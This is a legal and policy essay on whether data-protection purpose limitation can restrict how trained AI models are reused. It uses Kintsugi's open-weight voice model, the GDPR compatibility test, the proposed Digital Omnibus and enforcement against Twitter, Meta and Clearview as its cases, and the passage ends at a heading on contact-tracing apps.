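# Can purpose limitation constrain how powerful AI models are redeployed?

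## What purpose limitation is and what it means to redeploy a model

Purpose limitation is a rule of data-protection law that requires anyone who collects information about people to state in advance what it is for, and forbids later uses that are incompatible with that purpose. Lawmakers developed the rule in the 1970s and early 1980s, as governments and companies moved paper files onto computers, and it now applies to most organisations that handle personal data in the European Union. Personal data means information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. An AI model, by contrast, is software containing patterns extracted from data, often personal data. Its owner can use it for new tasks or give it to new users without passing on any records.

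The start-up Kintsugi, of Berkeley, California, spent seven years developing software that estimates from the sound of a person's voice how depressed or anxious that person is. *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* (Hart, 2026) reports that the company ran out of money while waiting for clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator of medical devices. Kintsugi announced on 11 February 2026 that it was closing (AI Directory, 2026), then released most of its technology publicly on Hugging Face. *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, Kintsugi's documentation for the model, says it was trained on about 863 hours of speech from some 35,000 people, matched with their scores on standard questionnaires for depression and anxiety. Kintsugi withheld the recordings for privacy reasons. The documentation lists the model's intended uses as mental health research,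 support for clinical decisions, and continuous monitoring of depression and anxiety, and warns against diagnosis without a clinician. Kintsugi's farewell letter asked people to "use it well", but the model's standard open-source licence, Apache 2.0, neither limits them to the intended uses nor forbids diagnosis without a clinician.

Hart raised the concern that an employer or insurer might run the model on people outside any clinic. Kintsugi had itself pitched the technology to insurers and employer programmes for screening. Its founder, Grace Chang, answered that the organisations with the most to gain from abusing the model also face the highest barriers to deploying it, and that underuse was the more likely problem. That may well be true of a large, regulated insurer, but it is less obviously true of a small software firm that adds a mood score to its recruitment product.

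Purpose limitation, where it applies, would stop the company from giving the 35,000 people's recordings to an employer who wanted to vet job applicants. But the model trained on those recordings is already available to that employer. Can any law, licence, contract or technical measure restrict a model to the purpose its makers trained it for, and can it reverse a new use that has already begun?

### The rule and its two halves

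The best-known version of purpose limitation is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, enforceable since May 2018. It requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" (quoted in Kornweitz, *Change as a trace of dominant norms*) and bars further processing that is incompatible with those purposes. The controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process the data, is responsible for complying.

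So the controller must first name the purpose, and must then stay within it or close to it. A clinic that collects telephone numbers to remind patients of appointments can also use them to announce a change of opening hours, but it can't sell them to a marketing firm. Lawyers call a new use that is close enough to the original purpose a compatible use. The controller may go ahead with it without fresh consent or a new law, and the GDPR has a legal test for compatibility. The two requirements depend on each other. If a company gives "improving our services" as its purpose, for example, hardly any later use will be incompatible with it.

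### What the authors of the rule feared

An early statement of purpose limitation appeared in *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a 1973 report of the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. One of its five principles was that a person must be able to prevent information obtained for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. The report came from an advisory committee on computerised records, chaired by Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation. Most members felt no great urgency when they first met in 1972, but they changed their minds after hearing more than 100 witnesses. They concluded that computers were making it much easier for record-keeping systems to affect people than for people to affect the systems. Their main example was the Social Security number, which was moving beyond its original purpose towards becoming an all-purpose identifier. The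 public feared that someone would use it to assemble dossiers from scattered files.

Congress adopted the principles in the Privacy Act of 1974 but weakened purpose limitation. A federal agency may disclose a record without consent for a "routine use", meaning a use compatible with the purpose of collection, and each agency publishes its own list of routine uses. The Act also did not cover most private companies. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) recounts that the United States applied the principles seriously only to government and credit reporting, while Europe extended them to all information processing by governments and businesses.

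The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, was more concerned with commerce. Its members were passing different privacy laws, which threatened to obstruct the flow of data across borders. Its 1980 guidelines set out both halves of the rule. The controller must specify the purpose by the time it collects the data, must limit later use to that purpose or others not incompatible with it, and must specify the new purpose each time it changes. The two exceptions are consent and "the authority of law". The OECD (2013) kept these basic principles when it revised the rest of the guidelines, and it reaffirmed them in 2021. The guidelines are a non-binding recommendation.

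A binding treaty followed in January 1981, the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing*, usually known as Convention 108. Article 5 requires that personal data be "stored for specified and legitimate purposes" and rules out incompatible uses. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) warns of "information power", and that the advantages computing gives to those who hold files could weaken the position of the people whose data they hold. It also warns that companies might move their processing to "data havens", countries with lax data protection laws or none.

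In Germany, purpose limitation gained constitutional force through a dispute over a census planned for 1983. The government meant to let local authorities use the returns to correct their own registers of residents. On 15 December of that year, the Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld the census but struck down the provisions for passing the data on. The judges worried that people who cannot tell what others know about them may think twice before joining a protest or a citizens' group. The court derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution and held that a legislature which compels people to hand over data must define the purpose precisely. It added that no piece of data is trivial under automatic processing, since the harm depends on what someone later combines it with. A few seconds of recorded speech, for example, seemed trivial in 1983 but no longer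 do.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights now includes the requirement of "specified purposes", and the GDPR contains the rest of the rule. Critics object that machine learning benefits from reusing data. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) collects their arguments. Two of these critics, the legal scholars Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins, wrote in 2016 that purpose limitation "will have to be abandoned". Biega and Finck conceded that reuse can do good, such as when recordings from voice-operated devices help to train software to predict the speaker's health. But they found that many systems could run on far less data than they use, and that the real obstacles include thin guidance, weak enforcement and the effort of removing personal data from a model after training. Their evidence comes from profiling, personalisation and automated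 decisions, where a purpose is comparatively easy to name.

### Function creep

Purpose limitation is meant to prevent what is usually called function creep, the gradual or sudden extension of a system or dataset to uses beyond those it was introduced for. Kornweitz gives the example of a company that uses a system for controlling workers' access to its grounds to track attendance or check who is wearing a face mask. Lageson (2026), in *Criminal Data Function Creep*, applies the term to criminal records that end up in automated background checks.

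Koops (2021) counted hundreds of publications a year that used the phrase "function creep" before anyone had analysed it. *The concept of function creep* defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". Proper activity is what the system is supposed to do. The change is transformative because it alters the kind of thing the system does, and imperceptible because each step resembles a small extension of the last. Innovation may also change a system deeply, but in function creep nobody has acknowledged that the change needs discussion. This definition is narrower than everyday usage because it excludes drastic new uses that a company announces openly. Its merit is that it locates the wrong in the missing debate, and so allows that some new uses are fine.

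A dispute in the English health service fits his account closely. Researchers in London had trained a model, Foresight, on the de-identified records of 57 million people to predict which illnesses patients would develop next. In May 2025 its use was still confined to Covid-19 research, though the researchers hoped it would one day support earlier treatment and better planning of care (Digital Health News, *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes*, 2025). A month later family doctors objected. They had supplied patient data for Covid-19 research and did not know that anyone was training an AI model on it (Digital Health News, *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). The chair of their professional body, quoted by the RCGP (2025), wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope". NHS England replied that a data-sharing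 agreement covered the project and that approved researchers worked inside a secure environment, but it paused the work for a review.

In a case like this, the law treats two kinds of reuse very differently. The first is training a model on data collected for Covid-19 research. The second would be using the finished model in ordinary care or for some other purpose. The doctors' complaint concerned the data, where purpose limitation most naturally applies.

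Kornweitz argues that the vocabulary of "creep" is misleading because it suggests an exception, when adaptability is a core feature of algorithmic systems and their makers build them to be repurposed. He is surely right about the technology, but it does not follow that limits are pointless. People also build vans to carry anything, and the law still restricts some cargoes. His objection does show that we cannot identify a system's original purpose by examining the system itself, so somebody has to declare it.

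### What there is to redeploy

A trained model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a program runs examples through the model, measures how far each answer is from the correct one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Once trained, the model runs without the examples. One uncompressed version of Kintsugi's model is a file of about 696 mebibytes, enough for about 180 million weights at four bytes each. Anyone with a copy of the file can run and alter the model.

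Kintsugi's engineers took Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, and continued training it on their own recordings until it estimated mood from the acoustics of a voice and disregarded the words. This further training on a smaller set of data is called fine-tuning. It costs far less than training from scratch, which is why so many specialised products are built from a few general ones. Foresight was also built from an existing model, Meta's language model Llama 2, as Ball (2025) reported in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*. Llama 2 is a general-purpose model, able to perform many different tasks and so released without one narrow purpose. The first half of purpose limitation is hard to apply to such a model because it may have no single purpose to specify.

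Control over how a model is redeployed also depends on where its weights are. Llama 2, Whisper and Kintsugi's model are open-weight models, which anyone may download and run on their own machines. A hosted model stays on servers that its developer or a cloud partner controls, and customers send it requests over a network. The host can refuse a request or close an account, but the publisher of an open-weight model can do neither once someone has downloaded it.

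### Forms of redeployment

Redeployment means putting an existing model to a new use or giving it to a new holder, whether or not anyone changes it. In the simplest case, the same holder puts the model to a new use. Kintsugi's team was experimenting with computer-generated speech to improve its health model when it noticed that the artificial voices lacked the signals the model detected, so the technology could also tell fake voices from real ones. The health tool thus gained a second use, fraud detection, within the same company. Chang told Hart that Kintsugi withheld that part from the public release for security reasons.

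A model can pass to a new holder by sale, by licence or, if its weights are open, by download. The new holder may have had no dealings with the people whose data trained the model, and may pass on copies in turn. On Hugging Face, another user has already published a compressed version of Kintsugi's model, *DAM TFLite Dynamic-Range Quantized Weights*, which is about a quarter of the original size and meant to run on small devices. On 20 test recordings, it put every speaker in the same severity band as the original did. Its page includes the original model's clinical warnings as text.

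Fine-tuning changes the model, so any assurance based on the original may no longer hold. It can add an ability, as when Whisper was fine-tuned to detect depression, or remove a restriction that the first developer trained into the model.

Integrating a model into a larger system can also change what it is used for, even if its weights stay the same. Suppose a recruitment platform runs recorded interviews through a voice model and uses the score, along with a dozen others, to rank candidates. The model works as it did before. The applicant, and possibly the employer, will never learn that it is being used.

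The remaining form of redeployment is the hardest to trace. Someone runs many recordings through a model, keeps the outputs, and trains a second model to reproduce them. The second model can imitate much of the first model's behavior without containing any of its weights, so its owner can truthfully deny having a copy. This also works on hosted models, since it needs only their outputs.

### Five questions for any purpose limit

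A rule that works for one of these forms may be useless for another, and a written ban may have no effect on any of them. Five questions help determine how much a given limit achieves.

1. Is the purpose specific? "Continuous monitoring of depression and anxiety", one of Kintsugi's intended uses, could describe a psychiatrist following a patient or a call centre listening to its staff.

2. Is the present holder bound? A promise by the first developer may not reach the third or fourth owner of a copy, and a list of intended uses is not a promise by anybody.

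3. Can a breach be seen, and by whom? A host may have logs of what customers asked for. A person who runs a downloaded model on a laptop leaves nothing comparable for a regulator to inspect.

4. Can someone act on a breach, and will they? This takes legal power, money and a motive, and the three do not always meet in one place. Kintsugi, the party best placed to care about its model, has closed. The people whose voices trained it would first have to find out.

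5. Does the remedy undo the use? NHS England could pause Foresight because the work took place inside an environment that it controlled. If Hugging Face removed Kintsugi's model tomorrow, every copy already downloaded would go on working, and so would any second model trained on its answers.

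## How the GDPR tests a new purpose

A company that wants to train a model on personal data it already holds must start with the purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, which requires that data be collected for specified purposes and not further processed in ways incompatible with them. Article 6(4) lists what the company must consider in deciding whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one. The company makes this assessment itself, without advance approval, and a regulator usually learns of it only after a complaint, a leak or an audit.

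### How specific the first purpose must be

The most detailed guidance is still Opinion 03/2013 of the Article 29 Working Party, a committee of national data-protection regulators that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced in 2018. The regulators were interpreting the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, but the wording has barely changed. They considered a purpose specific if it is detailed enough to show which processing it includes and which it leaves out. By that standard, "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" usually fail unless the controller adds detail. A purpose is explicit if the controller states it clearly enough for its staff, the regulator and the people concerned to understand it in the same way. A purpose is legitimate only if it complies with the law as a whole, so an employer can't satisfy the clause by announcing that it collects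 data to discriminate.

As a stated purpose, "developing AI" seems no more specific than "future research", while "training a program to draft replies to billing questions" is probably specific enough. Even a detailed description of a general-purpose model's training leaves its later uses unspecified.

The compatibility test applies only to data that the controller collected for another purpose, so it mainly protects data collected before the new purpose was added. If a company adds a properly specific training purpose to its privacy notice, training becomes one of the original purposes for all data it collects from then on. The company must still justify the training and be open about it, but for that data it doesn't have to show that training is compatible with its other purposes.

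### Consent or a law instead

A controller can skip the comparison of purposes if people consent specifically to the new use and are free to refuse. It can also do so if EU or national law provides for the new use, as when a tax authority demands records from a bank. Such a law must be a necessary and proportionate way to protect one of the public interests listed in Article 23(1), which include national security, the prosecution of crime and taxation.

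Few companies that want to train a model can rely on a law of this kind. Any of them could ask for consent, but writing to several million past customers is slow, many will never reply, and silence does not count as consent. So most try to show that training is compatible with the original purpose.

### The five factors and the Digi case

Article 6(4) tells the controller to take into account, among other things:

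1. any link between the original purpose and the new one;
2. the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned;
3. the nature of the data, especially whether it reveals health or other sensitive matters, or criminal convictions;
4. the possible consequences for those people;
5. the existence of safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other identifiers with codes.

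The article gives the factors no weights. The Working Party, whose opinion supplied most of them, thought that good safeguards could partly make up for weaknesses on other factors.

The EU's Court of Justice applied the factors in *Digi* (C-77/21), decided on 20 October 2022. Digi was a large Hungarian internet and television provider. In April 2018, after a server fault, it copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database to find and correct errors. It forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 a well-meaning hacker accessed the data of about 322,000 people in Digi's systems and told the company. The Hungarian regulator fined Digi 100 million forints for breaching purpose limitation and the separate rule against keeping data longer than necessary. Digi challenged the fine, and a Budapest court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the two rules.

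The judges treated the copying as further processing, which had to pass the compatibility test. They said the five factors reflect the need for a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the original purpose and the new one, and protect people's legitimate expectations about later use. Digi had collected the data to conclude and perform subscription contracts. Errors in a customer database can interrupt the service customers pay for, so testing and repair had such a link. The judges left the final decision on compatibility to the Budapest court, but held that Digi could not keep the test database after finishing the tests and correcting the errors.

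*Digi* allows fairly broad technical reuse of data inside a company, because customers benefit when their provider repairs its systems. But it also requires a concrete link between the old purpose and the new one, so a new purpose is hard to defend if its only connection with the old one is that the same data is useful for both.

### The legal basis is a separate question

The compatibility test determines only whether the controller may change the purpose. The GDPR also requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. Article 6(1) lists six, including consent, the performance of a contract with the person, and the legitimate interests of the controller or someone else. A controller that relies on legitimate interests has to identify the interest and show that the processing is necessary for it and that the rights and interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

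A use can pass one test and fail the other, although commentators often merge the two, perhaps because people's expectations and the controller's safeguards matter to both. A supermarket's legitimate interest in preventing theft may well allow it to install cameras, but that interest doesn't by itself allow it to search years of loyalty-card records, collected to give discounts, for customers who look like thieves.

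The Commission's 2012 draft of the GDPR would have let a controller pursue even an incompatible purpose if it could find a new legal basis other than its own legitimate interests. The Working Party objected that this would make the compatibility rule meaningless, and the provision was dropped. The final text still includes Recital 50, part of the explanatory preamble, which states that a compatible use needs no legal basis separate from the one that allowed the collection. Some companies infer that the original basis automatically covers any compatible reuse. This inference is risky because a recital cannot override an article, and a basis such as "necessary for the contract" often doesn't fit the new use.

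Under Article 13(3), the controller also has to tell people about the new purpose before using their data for it, which gives them a chance to object.

### Research and statistics

Under Article 5(1)(b), further processing for scientific or historical research, statistics, or archiving in the public interest shall "not be considered to be incompatible" with the original purpose, provided the controller adopts the safeguards in Article 89(1). These include using as little data as possible and pseudonymising it where possible. Lawyers disagree about whether this exempts researchers from the five-factor test or only creates a presumption that the new purpose is compatible.

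Much depends on what counts as research, which the GDPR's articles don't define. Recital 159 says the term should be read broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. Under that reading, an AI company could plausibly describe much of its training as research.

The GDPR's provision for statistical purposes would not cover every model, even though training is a statistical procedure. Recital 162 describes the result of statistical processing as aggregate data that nobody uses to make decisions about particular people, so a model that scores individual job applicants would not fit. In 2013, the Working Party made a similar distinction between analysing data to find general trends and analysing it to learn about individuals or make decisions about them. It thought the second kind of analysis would almost always require consent.

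### One archive of chats, two models

Suppose a broadband provider has ten years of customer-support chats, which it collected to answer questions and fix faults. It wants to use them to train an assistant that drafts replies for its own support staff. Later it decides to train a general-purpose model on the same chats and sell access to it.

The assistant is clearly linked to the original purpose, because it helps answer the same kinds of questions for the same company. The link is a little weaker than in *Digi*, where the repairs benefited the customers whose data the company had copied, because many of the people in the old chats have since left and won't benefit from the assistant. It is hard to name any concrete link for the general-purpose model. A complaint about a router helps that model write essays or computer code only because the complaint is text.

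On context, customers whose connection has failed have little choice but to describe the problem to their provider. They probably expect staff to read the chat and perhaps learn from it, but they are much less likely to expect their words to help build a product for strangers.

The nature of the data is the same in both cases, and the data is more sensitive than it first appears. Chats contain addresses and account numbers, and a customer who asks for more time to pay may explain that she has cancer. The GDPR prohibits processing health data unless an exception in Article 9 applies, and those exceptions do not include compatibility with the original purpose.

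The two uses differ more in their consequences. Models sometimes memorise fragments of their training data and reproduce them. The assistant may then reveal another customer's details to a member of staff who could already open the chat archive, whereas the general-purpose model may reveal them to anyone who pays for access. Safeguards are also more effective with the assistant. The provider can remove names, leave out chats about debt or illness, let customers opt out, and check drafts before anyone sends them. It can take most of the same steps before training the general-purpose model, but it has far less control over how people who pay for access then use that model.

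The assistant would probably pass the test, provided the safeguards are real. The general-purpose model would probably fail, mainly because its purpose is too weakly linked to the original one and customers would not have expected it. A regulator could disagree with either conclusion, since the test requires judgement.

The provider still needs a legal basis for training the assistant. Its contracts with customers are unlikely to supply one, because it can fix a router without training anything, so it would probably rely on legitimate interests. It might have a reasonable legitimate-interests case for training the general-purpose model too, but that purpose would still be incompatible with the original one. It would therefore have to ask for consent to use the old chats for that model.

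### The British rewrite

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, and revised the test for new purposes in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A new Article 8A keeps the five factors almost unchanged. The Act also lists purposes that count as compatible without weighing those factors, including research and statistics with safeguards, and a set of public-interest purposes such as responding to emergencies, detecting crime and protecting vulnerable people. Ministers can extend the public-interest set by regulation. Training a commercial model is not on the list, but research is, and the Act defines research to include commercial work that "can reasonably be described as scientific". A controller that originally relied on consent must normally ask for it again.

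The Act also measures compatibility against the purpose for which the current controller obtained the data, whatever the source. A firm that buys a dataset therefore starts with its own purpose, although the seller still has to justify the sale. The Act explicitly addresses the dispute over recital 50 by providing that compatibility alone does not make a use lawful.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

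The EU is considering its own changes. In November 2025 the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Its AI Act amendments are already in force, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), but its GDPR amendments are not. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, as Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Parliament expects to take its position in February 2027, so any of the GDPR amendments may still change.

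| | GDPR today | Commission, November 2025 | Council, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse for research, Article 5(1)(b) | "Not incompatible", given safeguards | Compatible, with no five-factor test | Compatible, with no separate test (April draft) |
| Meaning of research | No definition in the articles | Includes technological development; may serve a commercial interest | Requires independence, public benefit, sound method and verifiable results (April draft) |
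| Legal basis for AI | Controller chooses under Article 6 | Article 88c names legitimate interest; unconditional right to object | Article 88bis names legitimate interest; ordinary right to object (October position) |

The new AI article has had the most attention. Under the Commission's version, a company could treat developing or operating AI as a legitimate interest, subject to necessity, a balancing test and safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. In April 2026 the Council's presidency, the member state that chairs its meetings, wanted to delete the article. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining the presidency's draft, argues that the article added no legal certainty because regulators had already confirmed that AI developers can rely on legitimate interests. According to the note, the article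 would also single out one technology in a law meant to apply to all technologies, and it might suggest that one legal basis ranks above the others. The note adds that an unconditional right to object could be hard to honour in practice.

By October the article was back, renumbered 88bis. KIberblick reports that the balancing test remains because it is part of the legitimate-interest ground, and that the Article 21 right to object would apply whatever the legal basis. Ministers defended the whole package on economic grounds. Ireland's minister for European affairs, quoted in White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, predicted lower compliance costs and more innovation.

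The Austrian privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), called the result "digital expropriation". It argued that the article would make almost any AI use of personal data automatically lawful, including the use of chats and posts from decades ago. It added that the safeguards the Council mentions would apply anyway. The group has a point about the safeguards, and the Council's text is weaker than the Commission's in one respect. Article 21 lets a company refuse an objection if it has compelling grounds, while the Commission proposed an unconditional right to object.

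The claim about automatic lawfulness is harder to reconcile with the balancing test, which remains in place. It also conflates the legal basis with the purpose. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft built on the Commission's proposal, includes a recital on AI and legitimate interests under which a company must still meet all the GDPR's other requirements and principles, which include purpose limitation. If the final law keeps this requirement, the broadband provider would have a firmer legal basis for its general-purpose model but would still fail the compatibility test.

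For the same reason, supporters of the article may be overstating its effect. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, welcomes the Commission's version because it "removes significant legal uncertainty". That version would remove some uncertainty by writing into law what regulators have so far accepted only in guidance, including the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024. But a company that wants to train on an old archive would still have to deal with the purpose for which it collected the data.

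The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. White reports that they opposed the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data, which would have removed some data from the GDPR and therefore from purpose limitation. The Council dropped that plan but added an article under which pseudonymised data is not personal for a recipient who cannot identify anyone from it. Our broadband provider might hope to use this article to pass its chats to an AI developer. However, KIberblick notes that the data becomes personal again if it reaches someone who can identify the people. Chats are also poorly suited to this approach because customers type their names and addresses into them.

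The Council also narrowed an exception for sensitive data in AI training so that it would cover only data that ends up in a training set incidentally. A company that finds such data would have to delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

The change to the definition of research bears most directly on purpose limitation. The Commission's definition, quoted in Wyber's *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026), includes research that supports innovation, "such as technological development and demonstration". Combined with automatic compatibility, that could let a company skip the five factors by presenting its training as research. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed the Council's decision to remove the definition from an early draft. Under a recital in the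 February draft, a controller could not qualify merely by declaring that its work is research. In April the presidency reintroduced a narrower definition based on independence and public benefit, and at least three more drafts followed before the summer.

The definition is still in dispute. Science Europe, an association of research funders and research organisations, approved of the Council's progress in its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* of November 2026, but wants the definition to depend on how people do the research, regardless of its expected use. Wyber reports that the two members leading the work in Parliament have proposed opposing definitions. One follows the OECD's model for research and development, and the other covers only autonomous work in the public interest. Some of their colleagues want the law to confirm that developing and training AI can be scientific research,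 while others want to exclude it by name.

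## How the rule has been enforced against function creep

Controllers judge for themselves whether a new use of data is compatible with the original purpose, so the rule's effect depends a good deal on what happens when they judge wrongly or never ask. The best-documented cases involve three American companies, two pandemic apps, a European fingerprint database and the addresses on American tax records. In some of these cases the new use stopped before any regulator acted, while in others it has continued despite years of fines.

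### Twitter's security numbers

In May 2013 Twitter began asking users for a phone number or email address to protect their accounts, for example by sending login codes. It then let advertisers match those details against their own customer lists, or lists from data brokers, and target ads at the people they found. Between 2014 and 2019, more than 140 million people gave Twitter their details on the pretext of security, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. Twitter admitted the reuse in 2019 (letter from the Office of Senator Markey, 2026), before any regulator had discovered it, and said it had stopped that September.

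The United States has no general purpose-limitation law for companies, so the FTC treated Twitter's conduct as deception, because Twitter had told people it would use their data for one purpose and then used it for two. Twitter had also broken a 2011 settlement with the FTC that forbade it to misrepresent its privacy practices. Its own promises included a version of the European rule. The US Department of Justice's *Twitter Agrees with DOJ and FTC to Pay $150 Million Civil Penalty* records the allegation that Twitter falsely claimed to follow Privacy Shield, a transatlantic data scheme that barred uses incompatible with what users had authorised.

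Twitter settled in May 2022 for $150 million. It also accepted a ban on profiting from the data and had to tell affected users what it had done. According to the complaint, Twitter earned $2.99 billion from advertising in 2019, so the penalty was about 5% of that year's advertising revenue, though only an unknown share of that revenue came from the misused details.

The settlement also requires the company to review the privacy risks of new products before it launches them, and it runs until 2042. On 15 May 2026 X Corp., as Twitter is now called, asked the FTC to end it, which BCSA (2026), a California state agency, describes as a request for a pardon. The company argues that the order diverts engineers from innovation to paperwork and holds back American leadership in AI, and points to its ties with the AI developer xAI. The FTC (2026) took public comments until 2 July, ahead of a vote.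 Senator Markey objected in a letter that any offender could escape supervision by changing its name in this way. The AI argument seems to me a reason to keep the order, because X users' posts have helped to train xAI's chatbot, Grok, and a duty to examine new uses of old data therefore matters more to users now than it did in 2022.

### One user against Meta

Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded noyb, began trying to obtain his data from Facebook in 2011 and sued the company, now Meta, in 2014. People gave Facebook their data to use a social network, but the company also used it to personalise advertising and combined it with records of what they did on other websites and apps. When the GDPR took effect, Meta asked users to accept new terms of use, as Taylor Wessing's *What does the recent CJEU decision in Schrems v Meta mean for* explains.

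The case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled on 4 October 2024. The official notice of CJEU's *Case C-446/21, Schrems* (2024) lists purpose limitation among the provisions at issue, along with data minimisation, the rule that a controller may use only the data it needs. The judges' main answer, based on data minimisation, was that Meta could not combine and analyse for advertising all the personal data it held, with no time limit and no distinction between types of data.

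The second question came closer to purpose limitation. Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel, and the Austrian court asked whether that allowed Meta to use data about his orientation for advertising. The judges held that the remark did not entitle Meta to process other data about his orientation, gathered elsewhere, to show him advertisements. noyb's *CJEU* (2024) presents the ruling more broadly, as limiting the use of public data to the purposes for which people published it.

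In December 2025 Austria's Supreme Court ordered Meta to stop showing Schrems personalised advertisements without his consent, give him full access to his data and pay him €500. The case had reached that court three times, led to two references to the Court of Justice and cost more than €200,000 in total, according to JURIST's *Austria supreme court rules Meta’s personalized ads unlawful* (2025). The order to stop applies only to advertisements shown to Schrems, though other users can cite the judgment.

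### Photographs turned into a face-search database

Clearview AI, a New York company, copies photographs from social media, news sites and other public pages. Its software converts each face into a set of numbers and stores it with a link to the source. A police officer can upload a picture of a stranger and find other pictures of that person, often with a name attached. The *New York Times* exposed the company in January 2020. In May 2021, campaigners complained to five European regulators, according to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*.

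All five found against the company, and the Dutch regulator later did the same.

| Authority | Sanction | Purpose limitation among the grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, February 2022 | €20 million; deletion; ban on further collection | Yes |
| United Kingdom, May 2022 | £7.5 million; deletion | No |
| Greece, July 2022 | €20 million; deletion | No |
| France, October 2022 | €20 million; deletion; a further €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying | No |
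| Austria, May 2023 | No fine; deletion of one complainant's data | Yes |
| Netherlands, September 2024 | €30.5 million; four orders backed by further penalties | No |

Clearview's fines in euros total €95.7 million. It had paid none of this by April 2025, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by Greek and Italian journalists published by Solomon. The company has no office or assets in the EU that a regulator could seize, and no treaty obliges American courts to collect a European administrative fine. Greece's consulate in New York tried to deliver the Greek decision, but noted in September 2024 that nobody had come to receive it. A Greek official told Solomon that the authority had never expected to get the money and had chosen the maximum fine to name and shame the company.

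The deletion orders did not work either. Clearview's former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said that deleting French residents' data was impossible because nobody can tell from a public photograph whether a person has French citizenship. The database held over 30 billion images when the Austrian regulator ruled in May 2023. Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* reports that it held more than 60 billion two years later.

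The Dutch regulator has since looked for people against whom it can enforce the rule. It warned Dutch organisations that they risk heavy fines if they use Clearview, and confirmed to Solomon that it was investigating whether the company's directors are personally liable. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports that noyb filed the complaint in October 2025.

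In Britain, Clearview has at least contested its fine in court. A tribunal set the fine aside in 2023 because the company served only foreign police and government agencies. A higher tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025 and sent the case back for a ruling on the substance, but the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reports that Clearview obtained permission in December to appeal again. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company was still contesting the fine in October 2026, arguing that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that having to delete data could end its business.

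### How often regulators use the rule, and how long they take

Of the five authorities that fined Clearview, only Italy's cited purpose limitation, although the company's conduct looks like a clear breach of it. Clearview turned pictures that people had posted for their friends into a police tool. EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023) records the Austrian regulator's finding that the processing served "a completely different purpose" from the original publication.

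One likely reason is that other grounds were easier to prove. A company with no legal basis for processing faces has broken the law whatever the original purpose was. Another likely reason is that Clearview collected the photographs for face search from the start, so a regulator has to judge its conduct against the purpose of the person who posted the picture, as the Austrian regulator did. That argument would be much harder to make under the 2025 British rewrite, under which the relevant purpose is the one for which the current controller obtained the data.

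This habit of relying on other grounds also makes the rule's use hard to count. The largest public list of GDPR penalties is the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, run by the law firm CMS. It contained 3,059 fines in total when it displayed its page on the Italian decision, *Clearview Al Inc*. The tracker sorts fines into broad types of violation, with no separate type for purpose limitation. It lists the Italian fine, which cites Article 5(1)(b), under "non-compliance with general data processing principles", along with the Dutch fine, which doesn't cite it, so that category can't be used to count purpose-limitation fines. A usable count would require checking the articles cited in each decision, and it would still miss some fines because the Dutch regulator does not publish all of them, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in the Netherlands* (2026).

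Fines of any kind are rare. In January 2025, noyb calculated from EDPB figures that an average of 1.3% of cases before European data-protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 had ended in a fine.

Enforcement is also slow. The Twitter settlement came more than two and a half years after the company's admission, which is quick for this field. Schrems waited eleven years. After the British fine against Clearview, it took almost three and a half years to decide whether the regulator had jurisdiction over the company, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief*, and the appeal has since reopened the question. Ireland's regulator supervises many of the largest American technology companies because their European headquarters are there. In September 2026 it fined Google €403 million over location tracking after a six-year inquiry, according to Euronews' *Another Big Tech fine* (2026).

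An EU regulation adopted in November 2025 should shorten cross-border cases like the Irish ones. From April 2027, it will generally give the lead regulator 12 to 15 months to produce a draft decision, with extensions for complex cases. But a company can rebuild a product several times in 15 months, and the deadline does not cover appeals.

### Police and the contact-tracing apps

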